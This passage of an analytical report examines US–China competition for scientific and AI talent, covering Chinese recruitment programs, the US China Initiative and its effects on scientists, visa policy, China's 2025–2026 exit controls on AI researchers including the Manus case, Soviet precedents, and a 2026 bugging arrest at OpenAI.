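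The Senate staff found more worrying terms in other contracts. Some barred recruits from disclosing the agreement, and others gave the Chinese institution rights to anything the recruits invented. A scientist who signed either kind of contract could not also keep the promises he had made to an American funder.

### What the youth program achieved

In 2010 China set up a branch of the plan for researchers under 40, the Young Thousand Talents program, which avoided this problem by requiring recruits to work in China full time. It offered them 500,000 yuan tax-free and one to three million yuan to start a laboratory, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*.

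*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*, examined the program's first four cohorts. Its sample contained 339 scientists who had accepted an offer and 73 who had declined and stayed abroad. Judged by what they had published before returning, those who accepted were very good but, as a group, fell short of the top category, and the strongest candidates were more likely to decline.

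After moving back to China, the returnees published about 28% more papers than similar scientists who had stayed overseas. Shi and colleagues attribute this to larger teams and more money. Most of the gain came in papers on which the returnee was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. Young scientists who had worked in other people's laboratories overseas could run their own in China.

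The 28% probably overstates what the program would have done for the scientists who refused it, because those who expected to gain the most from a laboratory of their own had the best reason to accept, and matching cannot correct for that. The figure also counts only the returnees' own papers, so it leaves out any students they drew into their fields, as the émigré chemists had drawn in Americans.

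The result was still good for China, which hired productive laboratory heads with most of their careers ahead of them for less than one eminent part-time visitor cost. However, Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* points out that very few recruits were not Chinese, so the program mainly brought back part of the Chinese diaspora.

### Later programs and returning AI researchers

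Chinese institutions largely stopped using the name Thousand Talents in public after it drew American investigators' attention in 2018. In August 2023 Reuters reported that a program called Qiming had replaced it. The industry ministry runs Qiming, which concentrates on fields such as semiconductors and does not publish its recruits' names. Reuters described signing bonuses of three to five million yuan and help buying a home. An overview of Chinese personnel policy from Japan's science agency, JST, lists an "Enlightenment Plan", probably a literal translation of Qiming, beside Thousand Talents. Outsiders know little else about the program, and nobody has been able to repeat Shi and colleagues' study with Qiming recruits.

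The best-known AI researchers who recently returned to China joined private companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired a senior Google researcher in early 2025 to lead its basic research on AI models, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Companies with revenues like theirs can easily offer more than a state subsidy of a few million yuan, so state programs matter more to universities and to start-ups with little money.

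Two hirings do not establish a trend, and Sheehan and Zhuang found few moves from American companies to Chinese ones up to 2025. Such moves may have become more common since then, but studies of published papers would probably miss the change.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) reports that Attorney General Jeff Sessions declared "enough is enough" and named universities and research institutions among the places under threat. Prosecutors were to give priority to trade secret theft, hacking and economic espionage. They were also to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", people such as university researchers who pass technology to a foreign state but are not professional spies.

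Some of the cases concerned Chinese military hackers or intelligence officers, while others concerned professors who had left a Chinese position off a form. Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) reports that many of the charges were of the second kind. Prosecutors generally treated the omission as a false statement or grant fraud, so they did not have to show that any technology had gone to China.

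The department never defined what made a case part of the initiative, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* compiled their own list of 77 cases in December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants were still awaiting trial and others were in China, where American courts could not reach them. The rate for university scientists is more informative, since nearly all of them were in the United States and could answer the charges.

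*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academics were under open investigation and that prosecutors charged two dozen. Several of the prosecutions failed. After the arrest of Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. A judge acquitted the Tennessee engineer Anming Hu in 2021, and an appeals court threw out the last remaining conviction of the Kansas chemist Feng Tao in 2024. But Lieber's conviction stood, and Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to lying about Chinese funding and received a 37-month sentence.

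A separate campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American academic medical research, reached more scientists. In August 2018 the NIH began writing to universities about grant holders who might have undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 these inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Criminal charges were rare. Universities more often suspended a grant or dismissed the scientist, without a trial or any public finding.

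### The case for the investigations

Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the China Initiative, also gave one of the better defences of it. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, February 2022), he said that genuine national security concerns had driven the Justice Department's work. He mentioned four recent prosecutions for espionage on behalf of China, and agents who had stolen semiconductor technology and specially developed seeds.

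Courts have confirmed some of this. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal jet engine technology, partly by inviting an American company's engineer to China to give a talk. Another jury that year convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of stealing formulas for drinks-can coatings. Prosecutors said she had planned to use them in a Chinese company and had sought Thousand Talents support for it. A talent recruitment program can reward people who bring stolen technology even if it is not a spying operation.

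Undisclosed ties matter even when nobody steals anything. A funding agency needs to know whether another government has already paid for the same research and whether the scientist has enough time to do it. NIH officials also found that some scientists who reviewed grant applications in confidence had sent them to colleagues in China. Applicants can lose unpublished ideas this way.

Thorp, the editor of *Science*, accepted that the government had reasons to act, but he saw little evidence that the illegal activity it uncovered justified the investigations, and almost none that researchers had transferred trade secrets. He was right about the academic cases, most of which did not allege a transfer. The convictions for theft mainly involved company employees and professional intelligence officers, whom the Justice Department could have prosecuted without a special program. This complicates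 the argument over AI for both sides, because frontier researchers rarely apply for federal grants and mostly work for companies that have real trade secrets to lose.

### Why it ended, and attempts to bring it back

Olsen concluded that the China Initiative was "not the right approach". He said that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China, and that this perception was eroding the trust of communities whose help the department needed. He did not concede that prosecutors had been biased. His division would in future supervise academic cases itself and consider whether the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered and whether the case had a real connection to national or economic security. Scientists who corrected their own records would usually avoid prosecution.

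Congress addressed the issue through grant rules. A law enacted in August 2022 barred people in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programs from federal research awards, and applicants now have to certify that they do not belong to one. This is a sensible form of research security because a scientist can read the rule before deciding whether to sign a contract. Few of the defendants in the earlier cases had been able to do that with any confidence.

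Some members of Congress want to revive the China Initiative. In September 2024, the House passed a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" (for Chinese Communist Party) as part of a package of 25 bills about China. The American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter noted media reports that Republicans had bundled the bills partly to look tougher than Democrats before an election. The bill did not become law. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that a House committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 for a spending package with instructions to revive the program, and that negotiators removed the instructions in January 2026 after protests from civil rights groups.

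On 15 June 2026, a committee sent a new version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), to the full House. It would run for six years with its own funding, and it repeats the 2018 language about "nontraditional collectors" in laboratories and universities almost word for word. The bill also calls for yearly reports on how China uses AI to steal secrets. It includes none of Olsen's safeguards on intent and materiality.

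Defence lawyers say that much of the China Initiative has already returned without a new law. At a panel in June 2026, the former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China, most of which had not led to charges (Seth 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Some of his clients had had their homes searched, and border officers had stopped others. Fisher sees only researchers who need a lawyer, and the government has not published figures that would confirm or refute his account. If he is right, the investigations have become harder to assess, because a prosecutor who charges someone must eventually show a court the evidence, but an officer who questions a traveller need not.

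### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Most of those avoiding grants said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

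These figures are probably too high. A group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest sponsored the survey, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. The survey also took place during the pandemic, when respondents had other reasons to be afraid. In the previous year, 83% had been insulted outside work, and 65% gave anti-Asian violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67% who named government investigations. Even so, 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

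It is also much easier to consider leaving than to leave. The same researchers used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who had begun publishing in the United States and later moved abroad. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. The Stanford brief reports a 75% increase after the China Initiative began, a figure that is now widely cited.

If the 75% increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, when departures were already growing by 6% to 7% a year. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. Roughly 800 of that year's departures were therefore above the earlier trend, and they have to be attributed to the pandemic, the insults and the rapid improvement of Chinese universities as well as to the China Initiative. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that very few scientists have gone back to China compared with the number who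 remain.

Some of the 800 may still have been important. One scientist who left earlier, the head of a computer vision centre in Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China. He now runs an AI institute at Peking University. An article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked President Trump for sending him home.

### Fewer papers, and many fewer citations

Jia and colleagues looked for harm in scientists' publication records, so their results do not depend on what worried scientists said about themselves. They compared two groups of heads of American life science laboratories. The first was 35,140 who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. If the NIH's inquiries did harm, the first group should have fallen behind the second from 2019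 onwards.

Jia and colleagues estimate that after the American investigations began, scientists with past Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers in biomedical journals than they otherwise would have, and that those papers received about 10% fewer citations. The average scientist in the group had been publishing about six papers a year, so the loss was about one paper every eight years. Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether citations fell because the work became worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite it.

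Very few of these people were investigated. The 214 in the known NIH cases equal 0.6% of the 35,140, so even if all of them had stopped publishing, they could explain only a small part of a 10% fall, unless they were far more prominent than their colleagues. Most of the fall must have come from people nobody had accused. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they no longer dared to start projects with Chinese partners and had moved to topics where they had less experience. The fall was no larger at universities whose investigations had reached the press.

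Covid-19 is unlikely to have caused the whole decline, which began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. The pandemic may well have enlarged the decline in 2020 and 2021, since Chinese laboratories closed for long periods and American scientists who relied on them would have suffered.

The overall share of NIH-funded papers with at least one author abroad fell only slightly, from a peak of 34.1% in 2018 to 31.9% in 2023, according to *International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*.

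### Students who went elsewhere

The largest effects may involve people who never came to the United States. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used 129,223 online CVs of students who started doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019. It compared students with Chinese names to everyone else, before and after 2016, when hostility to China became a prominent theme in American politics.

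After 2016, the ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an American university. This was a fall of about 15%, since 24% of the whole sample chose one. Among graduates of the best universities, the fall was 5.7 percentage points. Those who had studied in the United States also became 4% less likely to take their first job there.

Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese students chose not to come to the United States between 2016 and 2019. A simpler calculation gives a lower number: about 6,900 had been starting each year, and 15% of that over four years is roughly 4,100. On either estimate, the United States lost far more future scientists because students chose not to come than through all the prosecutions and dismissals combined.

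Most of them left China for Britain and especially for other English-speaking countries such as Canada and Australia. The share enrolling in Chinese universities did not rise. This result would at best make no difference to a government trying to keep knowledge from China, since Chinese students can return home from Canada as easily as from the United States.

The team also studied established researchers. Those in the United States with Chinese names became 8 to 11% less productive than comparable colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Scientists in China who had relied heavily on American research suffered little or no decline, even though they began to cite it less. This conflicts with Jia and colleagues' finding that the worst-affected fields grew more slowly in both countries. The evidence of harm is stronger for the United States, because both studies found harm there,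 while the estimate of Chinese losses rests on a correlation across fields.

Many of the effects began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, which weakens the case that the initiative caused them. They also extended to Americans with Chinese surnames who had no professional connection with China. Enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, although earlier research had found no rise in refusals of Chinese student visas. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting more to perceived hostility than to any particular policy. If so, ending the initiative in 2022 could have repaired only part of the damage. The data are also limited because scientists choose whether to post a CV, and a computer program estimated their ethnicity from their names.

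### Visas in 2025 and 2026

The United States had already tightened its visa policy during Trump's first term. In 2018 the State Department shortened visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields, and in 2020 Trump barred those with links to institutions that support the Chinese military's technology programs.

The Trump administration made conflicting statements in 2025, and Chinese students considering a five-year American doctorate could not safely rely on them. In May the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. By August Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number it then had.

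In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B visa applications for workers outside the United States. The H-1B is the main work permit for skilled foreigners. From February 2026 the government also weighted the annual H-1B lottery towards better-paid jobs. Neither measure singles out Chinese citizens or does much to stop an AI company from hiring the researcher it wants most. The charge is trivial for a company that offers eight-figure pay, but it is more than a typical postdoctoral researcher earns in a year, so it falls hardest on the universities and small firms where future frontier researchers train.

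China took the opposite course a few days later. From 1 October 2025 it offered a new K visa to young foreign graduates in science and technology, who do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The contrast was good publicity, but the people China has managed to recruit are Chinese citizens abroad, who don't need a visa to return. The K visa is for foreigners, who largely ignored Thousand Talents, and it doesn't address their likely reasons. The Quincy Institute, an American research organization that favours military restraint, lists political controls, ideological oversight and strict data rules among the things that make foreign researchers hesitate.

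### Did recruitment and suspicion feed each other?

The security dilemma suggests that when China recruits scientists, American officials begin to distrust the scientists it might recruit, and that this distrust makes those scientists more willing to listen to China's offers.

China's recruitment of scientists clearly contributed to the American investigations. American officials cited the talent programs as a reason for them, and some scientists had in fact failed to disclose part-time contracts. But Thousand Talents was ten years old when the China Initiative began, and for most of that time American universities had known about it and hardly objected. Recruitment alone doesn't explain why suspicion rose when it did. The trade dispute and the 2016 election campaign probably mattered more.

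It is less certain whether suspicion helped China to recruit. Of the scientists with Chinese surnames who left the United States in 2010, 48% went to mainland China or Hong Kong, and by 2021 the share was 67%. American hostility could explain the increase by making Chinese offers more attractive, but so could an improvement in the offers themselves. The students in Flynn and colleagues' data were free to go anywhere, and most chose another English-speaking country.

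Chinese state media see an advantage. *重启“中国行动计划”？* ("Restart the 'China Initiative'?"), a June 2026 commentary by Zhang (张) (2026) in the government's *Science and Technology Daily*, argued that the United States was isolating itself. Its evidence was almost entirely quotations from Americans, including Gang Chen, and the 75% increase in departures. Secrecy is also part of the cycle. Chinese institutions stopped advertising their recruits after 2018, perhaps only to protect them from investigation. An American official who finds a hidden contract today has more reason to suspect wrongdoing than one who found a name on a public list in 2012.

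The first four cohorts in Shi and colleagues' study received their offers before the China Initiative, and the strongest candidates tended to refuse. If American suspicion has helped China, later cohorts should contain fewer refusals, especially among scientists who already had good posts in the United States. Records of those later offers would be better evidence, but China holds them and has little reason to release them.

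An economist could also compare departures for China across countries without needing China's help. Recruiters made similar offers to Chinese scientists in Canada, Britain and Germany, whose governments had no program like the China Initiative. If departures after 2018 rose much faster from the United States than from those countries, American policy would be the most likely cause. If they rose at the same rate from all four countries, China's money and laboratories would explain most of the change. Publication databases already contain the data needed to study university scientists, but someone would have to trace the job histories of AI researchers at private companies one at a time.

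## China's limits on foreign travel by AI researchers

While the Thousand Talents Plan and its successors were paying scientists to come to China, the government left most private-sector researchers free to travel. Since early 2025 it has tried to stop some AI researchers from going abroad, even for short trips. Some of these exit controls are in published law, but the ones that seem to affect the most AI researchers are unpublished, and outsiders know of them only from journalists' unnamed sources.

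### What happened when

The main reports came from the *Wall Street Journal*, The Information, the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg. Their entries in this table show the date of the report, except for the Manus ban.

| Date | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 | Officials advise leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States | *Wall Street Journal* |
| Later in March 2025 | DeepSeek staff hand in their passports | The Information, unnamed sources |
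| March 2026 | Officials tell two founders of the start-up Manus that they may not leave China | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources |
| 26 May 2026 | Leading AI staff at private companies need approval to travel abroad | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |
| 1 June 2026 | Government publishes outbound investment rules, in force from 1 July | Published law |
| 31 July 2026 | Government publishes exit and entry rules, in force from 15 September | Published law |
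| 28 September 2026 | Some spouses and children also need approval | Bloomberg, unnamed sources |

Accounts differ on when DeepSeek employees' passports were confiscated. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, says the controls began "earlier this year", but also that they followed shortly after the release of R1, which was in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* had already covered the story in March 2025.

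It is less clear who took the passports. Asia Business Daily attributes the decision to the government in one sentence and to DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, in another. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* noted that nobody had confirmed who gave the order. The difference may not matter much, since a company that China's leaders had just begun to court would be unlikely to ignore a hint from them.

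According to The Next Web, officials feared that travelling researchers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Such a detention had a precedent in 2018, when Canada arrested the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States, on fraud charges that an American court later dismissed.

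The approval rule also began before the public heard of it. Bloomberg's September report, summarized by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), dates the restrictions on private companies to the beginning of 2026. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) explains that they apply to founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* adds that officials choose whom to restrict by the importance of their work as well as by seniority.

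Several news organizations have described similar controls over a year and a half, so the practice very probably exists. Nobody outside the government knows how many people it covers. The Next Web reported several thousand researchers but gave no source.

### What the published rules allow

The exit rules are State Council Order No. 841, a regulation of 19 articles. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July 2026, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, lets officials stop three groups of Chinese citizens from leaving:

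- people who have served a short police detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally, for six months to three years after the penalty ends
- people who broke the law abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests, for six months to three years after they return
- people who violate export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, with no stated limit

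The third ground is the most likely to affect AI researchers. The commerce ministry or another central government department decides whether to impose a ban, and immigration officers enforce it. Ning Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, also points out that the regulation sets no time limit on bans. A ban could therefore last until the department that imposed it chooses to lift it.

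Under Article 6, the ministry must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to seek redress. The regulation creates no appeal of its own, but under China's general administrative law a citizen can ask the ministry to reconsider or can sue it. However, the ministry need not tell the person anything if doing so might affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". A person who isn't notified may learn of the ban at the airport and have no stated reason to contest.

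The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read the third ground narrowly. They argue that officials must find both a violation and a possible danger, and cannot stop anyone merely because of her job or employer. A professor at a police university says the same in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, thought the provision also supported bans on people who had not broken export rules, but the wording favours the narrow reading.

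Article 12 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Exit and Entry Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), which remains in force, already lets central government departments stop any citizen who may endanger national security or interests from leaving the country, whether or not that person has broken a rule. Order 841 is narrower, so it adds little power over researchers. It does add a duty to give reasons, though with a large exception, and it serves as a public warning. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, said the restrictions "send a message" about leaks.

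Researchers can also easily break the technology rules by accident. China has restricted exports of some AI techniques since 2020, and Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, a portable device or even a conversation could count as an export. A researcher who explains an unpublished method over dinner in Singapore might be committing a violation if the method is restricted. Chong Ja Ian, another political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders won't know how broadly officials interpret the rules until there are cases.

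China's immigration authority told Global Times that the regulation would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business. Experts quoted by the newspaper correctly noted that the United States can also refuse a passport on security grounds. American officials once kept Qian Xuesen in Los Angeles County for five years, but no American rule requires an engineer at a private AI company to ask permission before taking a holiday abroad.

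Song and Guan write that Order 841 introduces no general system of exit approval, and nothing in Article 4 covers a spouse who has broken no rule. The practices Bloomberg reported therefore go well beyond the new regulation. An engineer whose employer has locked up her passport is legally free to leave China but cannot board a flight out. She may also have no decision to appeal, because no ministry has issued one.

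The outbound investment rules, Order No. 837, address the same problem through companies. Article 13 bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, training people overseas or giving remote guidance, according to the translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. Transferring restricted technology requires a permit. Few laws treat tacit knowledge as an export, although Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) compares this one to an American rule on "deemed exports", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as exporting it.

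### How Manus left China and had to come back

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding on its own. A start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan launched it in March 2025, having built it largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. That summer the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, attributes the move partly to American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

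Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Ten days later, China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess the deal, as Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) records. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the company's chief executive and chief scientist, who both lived in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country as it reviews sale* (2026) reports that they could still travel within the country. The authorities have announced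 no criminal charge against either man.

On 27 April the Commission prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw from it. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*. The legal basis was a security review of foreign investment that the government had never publicly used before, according to Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* (2026). The Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) says more cautiously in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition in the AI sector.

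Meta had owned Manus for four months when China blocked the purchase, although Prior and others describe the purchase as only attempted. Separating the two companies took about four more months. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had created since the sale. In September TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were running Manus independently again.

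### What officials could learn from Manus

Because Manus had no factory, its founders could dismiss the local staff, take the people and code they needed to Singapore, and register the company there within months. Both companies were outside China when Meta made its offer to buy Manus, but the founders were still Chinese citizens, and they came when Chinese officials summoned them.

It is unclear how much the travel ban helped undo the sale. Meta had its own reason to comply, since it received about $18 billion in revenue from advertisers based in China in 2024. But an order to a Singaporean company would have carried less weight if the company's founders had also been in Singapore.

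An official would naturally conclude that control has to begin before people leave, and the later rules fit this. The law firm Freshfields notes that moving Chinese technology into a Singapore holding company now counts as an outbound investment, which the government can review even if no foreign buyer has appeared. Freshfields expects officials to ask where a technology was developed and pay little attention to where the company is registered. Investors who refuse to comply face fines of up to 1% of the amount invested, which are unlikely to deter founders expecting to share $2 billion. The government can also make them dispose of the asset, which is a much stronger threat.

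The policy began before the Manus deal, however. DeepSeek's staff had handed in their passports nine months before Meta bought Manus. Officials had worked on the outbound investment rules for more than a year, and the State Council approved them on 17 April 2026, ten days before the order to undo the deal. Geopolitechs notes that neither the rules nor the official explanation mentions Manus. The case probably strengthened the position of officials who already wanted tighter control, and Bloomberg's sources say it made officials more worried about losing technology and talent.

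Chinese founders could also learn from Manus. Those who want to build a company abroad should probably leave China before the company is as valuable as Manus, at $2 billion, and should be wary of invitations to meetings in Beijing.

### Whether the controls help China

Exit controls are most useful for keeping a whole team from leaving, because a team is far harder to replace than one engineer. Stopping a few founders and senior researchers makes it much harder for the team to move and takes the government almost no effort.

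The limits have probably gained China little so far, because there is little sign that such researchers were leaving. The core of DeepSeek's team, for example, seems to have stayed together. Some of its members may have stayed because they had no passport, but they also had interesting work at a famous company.

An indefinite travel ban makes more sense as a way to keep researchers in China than as a way to protect secrets. Secrets in AI go out of date quickly, so a wait of six months or a year before travel would be enough to protect most secrets.

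The controls mainly burden people they do not yet cover. Bloomberg's September report raised the possibility that Chinese specialists with global ambitions will have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. A 22-year-old with an offer from a foreign university is not on any list of restricted researchers. If she expects to be added as soon as her work becomes important, she has a reason to leave now and build her career abroad.

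Researchers already abroad have a reason to stay there. Taking a job in Beijing used to be reversible. Now a successful returnee, her husband and her children may need permission to travel abroad, even to visit her former colleagues. The second ground in Article 4 adds a risk, because a ban for unlawful conduct abroad starts on the day a person comes home.

These losses could easily be larger than the gain. Only ten of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed moved back to China, but one of them founded Moonshot AI. If today's controls had existed then and deterred half of the ten from returning, China might have gone without one of its best AI companies. To make up for that, the controls would have to keep in China someone equally important who would otherwise have left.

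Nusca quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. In Prior's article, the economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero says that limits on skilled workers will do more damage than limits on money, because an engineer who cannot travel is hard to replace. The law professor Henry Gao sees the controls as a sign that the government is worried about a weak economy. His explanation fits AI researchers poorly, since the passport reports began just after DeepSeek's greatest success, though it may be true of the limits on capital.

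All of this is still a prediction, because the controls are too new for their effects to appear in career data, and the students most likely to react to them have not yet had to decide whether to return to China.

### Soviet exit controls

The Soviet Union restricted travel much more severely than China does, and did so for decades. Citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, and usually a workplace reference approved by Communist Party officials. Scientists allowed to attend a foreign conference generally had to leave their families behind, which gave them a strong reason to return. A rule that makes a Chinese researcher's spouse and children ask for permission to travel gives officials the same hold over the researcher.

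Soviet scientists who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs. Officials then refused many of them, saying they had once had access to secrets. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in automatic control, applied in 1971 and could not leave until 1988, when any secrets he knew were worthless. In 1972 the Soviet government also began charging educated emigrants for their degrees. It stopped enforcing the charge within a year, under American pressure, but in 1974 Congress still passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade to freedom of emigration.

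Soviet controls kept scientists in the country, and mathematics and physics there remained excellent. But many of those scientists were waiting for a chance to leave. When the controls collapsed, more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated, according to Borjas and Doran, and they tended to be among the more productive. Russia kept a milder version for people with access to state secrets. Its 1996 law allows a travel ban of five years from their last contact with secret material, which a commission can extend to ten. Order 841 gives Chinese researchers no limit that firm on how long a ban can last.

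China lets hundreds of thousands of students go abroad and restricts researchers later, once they become valuable, whereas the Soviet Union confined nearly everyone. China's approach is far better for the students and for Chinese science, but it allows talented students to avoid the controls by leaving early. To prevent this, the government would have to restrict students as well, and it would lose the foreign training that many of its best researchers have had.

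### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists, whose salaries had become almost worthless, would leave for Iran, Iraq or North Korea, which could pay more. Late in 1992 Russian officials stopped a group of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea.

That year the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. From 1994 it paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, often with foreign partners. Much of the money went directly to the scientists, tax-free, so their institutes did not absorb it. Tens of thousands of people took part. Russia left in 2015, and the Center is now based in Kazakhstan.

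Many of the Center's scientists worked only part-time on its projects and kept their posts at weapons institutes. The Center had limited knowledge of what they did with the rest of their time, a problem that American government auditors raised in 2001. A grant could therefore help a scientist feed his family while he continued weapons work for his own country.

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber tested how Western assistance affected scientists' attitudes in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% of the 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists they surveyed said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance worked and that Western governments should not end it early.

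This evidence is encouraging, but it is based on what people told an interviewer. Far fewer than a fifth of Russian scientists ever took such a job, and some who had Western funding may have given the answer they thought their funders would like. Grants also did not go to scientists at random. The scientists who won them may have been better at their work, or had more friends in the West, and so had less interest in Iran to begin with. Ball and Gerber could adjust for some of these differences, but probably not all.

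China could not simply copy the Center's grants. If those grants worked, it was because a modest sum meant a great deal to physicists whose salaries had collapsed, whereas leading Chinese AI researchers are already well paid. A better offer would include more computing power for their own ideas and a firm promise that they could travel abroad. The government could make that promise immediately, but American export controls limit how many advanced chips it can provide.

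## Spying and staff vetting at American AI companies

China restricts its AI researchers' travel for fear that they will take valuable knowledge abroad. American AI companies share this fear, but they depend on foreign researchers and cannot take away employees' passports. They can only choose whom to hire, limit what each person sees and watch for suspicious behavior. An arrest in San Francisco in October 2026 made those choices a political issue.

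### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Nine days later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

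Prosecutors charged him with a single offence, intercepting oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to five years in prison if convicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he took a trade secret or that anyone else heard the recordings. By early December they had not charged him under any law that would.

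| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications (charged) | He deliberately recorded private conversations without consent | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets (not charged) | He took a secret for the benefit of someone other than its owner, knowing or intending that the owner would suffer | 10 years |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (not charged) | He worked under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |
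| Economic espionage (not charged) | He stole a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government | 15 years |

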